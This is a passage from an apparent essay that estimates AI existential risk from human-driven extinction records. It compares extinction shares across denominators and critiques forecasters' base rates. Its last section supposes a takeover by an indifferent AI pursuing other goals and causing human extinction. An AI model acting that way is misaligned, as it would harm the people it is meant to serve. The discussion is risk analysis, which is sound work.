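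He wrongly states that about 34% of all mammals died out in the late Quaternary extinctions. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) counted 351 mammal species lost over the past 126,000 years, about 6% of 6,065. The 34% is the loss among continental mammals of 10 kg or more (168 of 493 species), and Freitas-Groff correctly labels it as a figure for large and medium-sized mammals.

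The error matters to Steinhardt's argument because he compares the 34% with the 4% he would expect from ordinary extinction over 40,000 years. A loss of 6% would be only slightly higher than that. But his 4% also looks too high. Andermann and colleagues estimate that 126,000 years ago mammal species were dying out at about 1/25 of the rate he assumes. At that rate, about nine species would have died out in 40,000 years, not 240. So he is right that the losses were far above normal, although his numbers don't show it.

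### How the denominator changes the answer

Steinhardt's slip turned a 6% loss into a 34% loss without changing a single extinction. The same thing can happen without anyone making a mistake, because a forecaster has to choose which species to divide by:

| Species counted | Lost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Land mammals of a tonne or more, late Quaternary | 46 of 57 | 81% |
| Continental mammals of 10 kg or more, late Quaternary | 168 of 493 | 34% |
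| Birds, past 126,000 years | about 1,430 of 12,300 | 11.6% |
| All mammals, past 126,000 years | 351 of 6,065 | 5.8% |
| Species assessed for the Red List, since 1500 | 989 of 163,022 | 0.6% |
| All known plants and animals, since 1500 | 912 of nearly 2 million | about 0.05% |

The top figure is more than a thousand times the bottom one. Losses also varied widely by region. The Caribbean lost 47 of its 92 mammal species over the 126,000 years, while Africa lost 15 of 1,027.

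The number of extinctions is uncertain, especially for birds, whose thin bones often leave no fossils. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke, Sayol and colleagues, 2023) models how many extinct species researchers would have found on each of 69 island groups if they had searched as thoroughly as they have in New Zealand. It estimates that people have helped wipe out about one bird species in nine, and that 55% of the lost species are still undiscovered. If the estimate included only birds known from bones or written records, the share would be about 5.6%.

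That estimate is probably too low, since Cooke and colleagues assume that no undiscovered bird species died out on a continent. The figures since 1500 are also minimums, because the Red List, the IUCN's catalogue of threatened species, covers fewer than one in ten known species, and researchers have barely begun to assess insects. Published totals also differ slightly. *Evolving conservation* cites 927 extinctions between 1500 and 2025.

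Counting only extinctions also leaves out much of the harm. Bergman and colleagues estimate that the number of large wild animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years, including losses among species that survived. By July 2026 the Red List covered 175,909 species and classed almost 50,000 of them, about 28%, as threatened, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). A forecaster worried about billions of deaths, and not only about human extinction, would want figures like these, which are mostly higher than the extinction figures.

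### Falling rates and changing causes

Using a starting probability also means assuming that the future will resemble the period it came from. Saban and Wiens found that extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since slowed. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found much the same for genera. They counted 102 lost since 1500, with the highest extinction rates in the decades around 1900. Even among birds and mammals, the worst-affected groups, fewer than 2% of genera have gone extinct.

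Conservation explains some of the slowdown, but people had also already reached most of the places where species were easiest to wipe out. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* reports that islands make up 6.7% of the world's land but account for about 70% of documented extinctions since 1500. Cooke and colleagues found that bird extinctions rose steeply when people reached new islands, then fell as the vulnerable species ran out. The worst wave peaked around 1300, at about 80 times the normal rate.

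The recent dip in extinction rates may not last. Some species have already declined too far to survive but will take decades or centuries to die out, and officials are slow to declare a species extinct. Andermann and colleagues project that another 558 mammal species will go extinct by 2100 if current trends continue. They base this forecast on the present condition of living species, and Wiens considers threat levels the best available clue to future extinctions.

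The causes of extinction have also changed. Mongabay's *A slowdown not salvation* (2025) reports that extinctions from invasive species and overharvesting have declined, while those from habitat loss have increased. Three-quarters of the recent extinctions on continents were in rivers and lakes. Saban and Wiens found that a group's past losses are a poor guide to how threatened it is now, and they warn against using past rates to predict future ones. The extinction rate of island snails eaten by introduced predators is therefore a poor guide to the future of mainland snails losing their habitat, and an even poorer guide to the future of people living with AI.

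### Which animals people resemble

Choosing the denominator is harder because people don't clearly belong to one of these groups. By weight they belong with the megafauna, and continental mammals of 50 to 150 kg lost 41 of 113 species, or 36%. People also have few children and mature slowly, as was generally true of the species that suffered most.

In other respects people are nothing like those animals. There are eight billion of us, we live on every continent, and we eat almost anything. Island species make up about 20% of all plant and animal species but nearly two-thirds of recent extinctions, so an island species was roughly eight times as likely to die out as a mainland one. Large numbers and a wide range offer only partial protection, though. There were once billions of passenger pigeons, and woolly mammoths lived across much of the northern hemisphere, but both species died out. Primates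 have lost 23 of 430 species, or about 5%. Neanderthals were more like us than any of these animals, but nobody is sure why they disappeared.

Intelligence may slightly lower a species' risk of extinction. Steinhardt cites a 2022 study by Dembitzer and colleagues, who found that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in the late Quaternary. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* found no significant effect of relative brain size in birds. Steinhardt would rather know whether more intelligent species tend to drive others extinct, but he found no data on that.

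Experience of the threat mattered more. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a forum post, suggests that people could adapt to AI as Africa's large animals adapted to people over hundreds of thousands of years. People would have far less time, but they can change laws and AI designs much faster than animals evolve.

These traits mattered because of how the animals died. Slow breeding made large mammals vulnerable to hunters, but it would make little difference if AI-run industry poisoned the air or a war killed most people within a year. A wide range protects a species from a local danger, but it is less useful against AI systems that already operate in nearly every country. A forecaster therefore needs a theory of how AI would kill people before deciding which animals people resemble, and past human-driven extinctions can't provide that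 theory.

### One species behind hundreds of extinctions

Nearly all the losses in the extinction record trace back to *Homo sapiens*, so however many there are, they mostly show the effects of one newly capable agent. This makes them good evidence about which species are vulnerable but poor evidence about what such agents usually do.

Freitas-Groff's division by eight or 450 is an attempt to deal with this. It treats each ape or primate species as a separate trial, nearly all of which ended harmlessly. For threatening inventions he uses a rule that adds half a success and half a failure to the record before taking the proportion, so that a short record doesn't give a probability of 0 or 100%. Applied to newly capable species, the same rule gives these chances that the next one will cause widespread extinctions:

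| Species that count as trials | Trials | Trials that ended in widespread extinctions | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Great apes | 8 | 1 | 17% |
| Primates | 450 | 1 | 0.3% |

The fossil record doesn't settle which row is right. Gibbons never had an advantage over other animals close to the one people have, so including them probably understates the danger. But a single trial is too little evidence to support an estimate of 75%.

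Siberian hunters, Polynesian sailors and European colonists reached different places thousands of years apart, and species died out after many of these arrivals. Andermann and colleagues found that extinction rates rose around the time people reached Australia, the Americas and Madagascar. These repeated extinctions are hard to attribute to a single culture. But all these people had human appetites and bodies, and AI systems may differ from them more than these groups differed from one another.

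Introductions of mammals come closer to separate trials, because people have released many kinds on many islands. Freitas-Groff's figures imply that each additional predator raised a given bird species' chance of dying out by about 0.6 percentage points. That estimate is based on far more cases than the megafauna figures are, but rats and cats are a much weaker comparison for superhuman AI.

### Why most extinctions being unplanned doesn't settle the kind of risk

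Few of these extinctions were deliberate, but that gives little reason to think that most AI risk is structural, arising from causes such as competition between companies, rather than from a takeover by an indifferent AI. A disaster caused by competing companies would probably be unplanned, and so would human extinction after such a takeover, because the AI would be pursuing some other goal. Even if 95% of past extinctions were unplanned (nobody has measured the true share), that would fit both views of AI risk about equally well.

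A more useful count would compare victims who faced a far more capable outsider with victims who didn't. The extinctions people caused can't provide that comparison, because every species on the list faced one. Human catastrophes are closer to the second case, since the people who caused them and the people who died were mostly of similar ability. The colonisation of the Americas is a partial exception, although disease caused most of the deaths. Steinhardt lists 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Many had several causes, and none came close to killing everyone. This is mild evidence that structural disasters are less likely to kill everyone when no more capable outsider is involved, but nearly all of these events happened before anyone had nuclear weapons or could engineer a virus.
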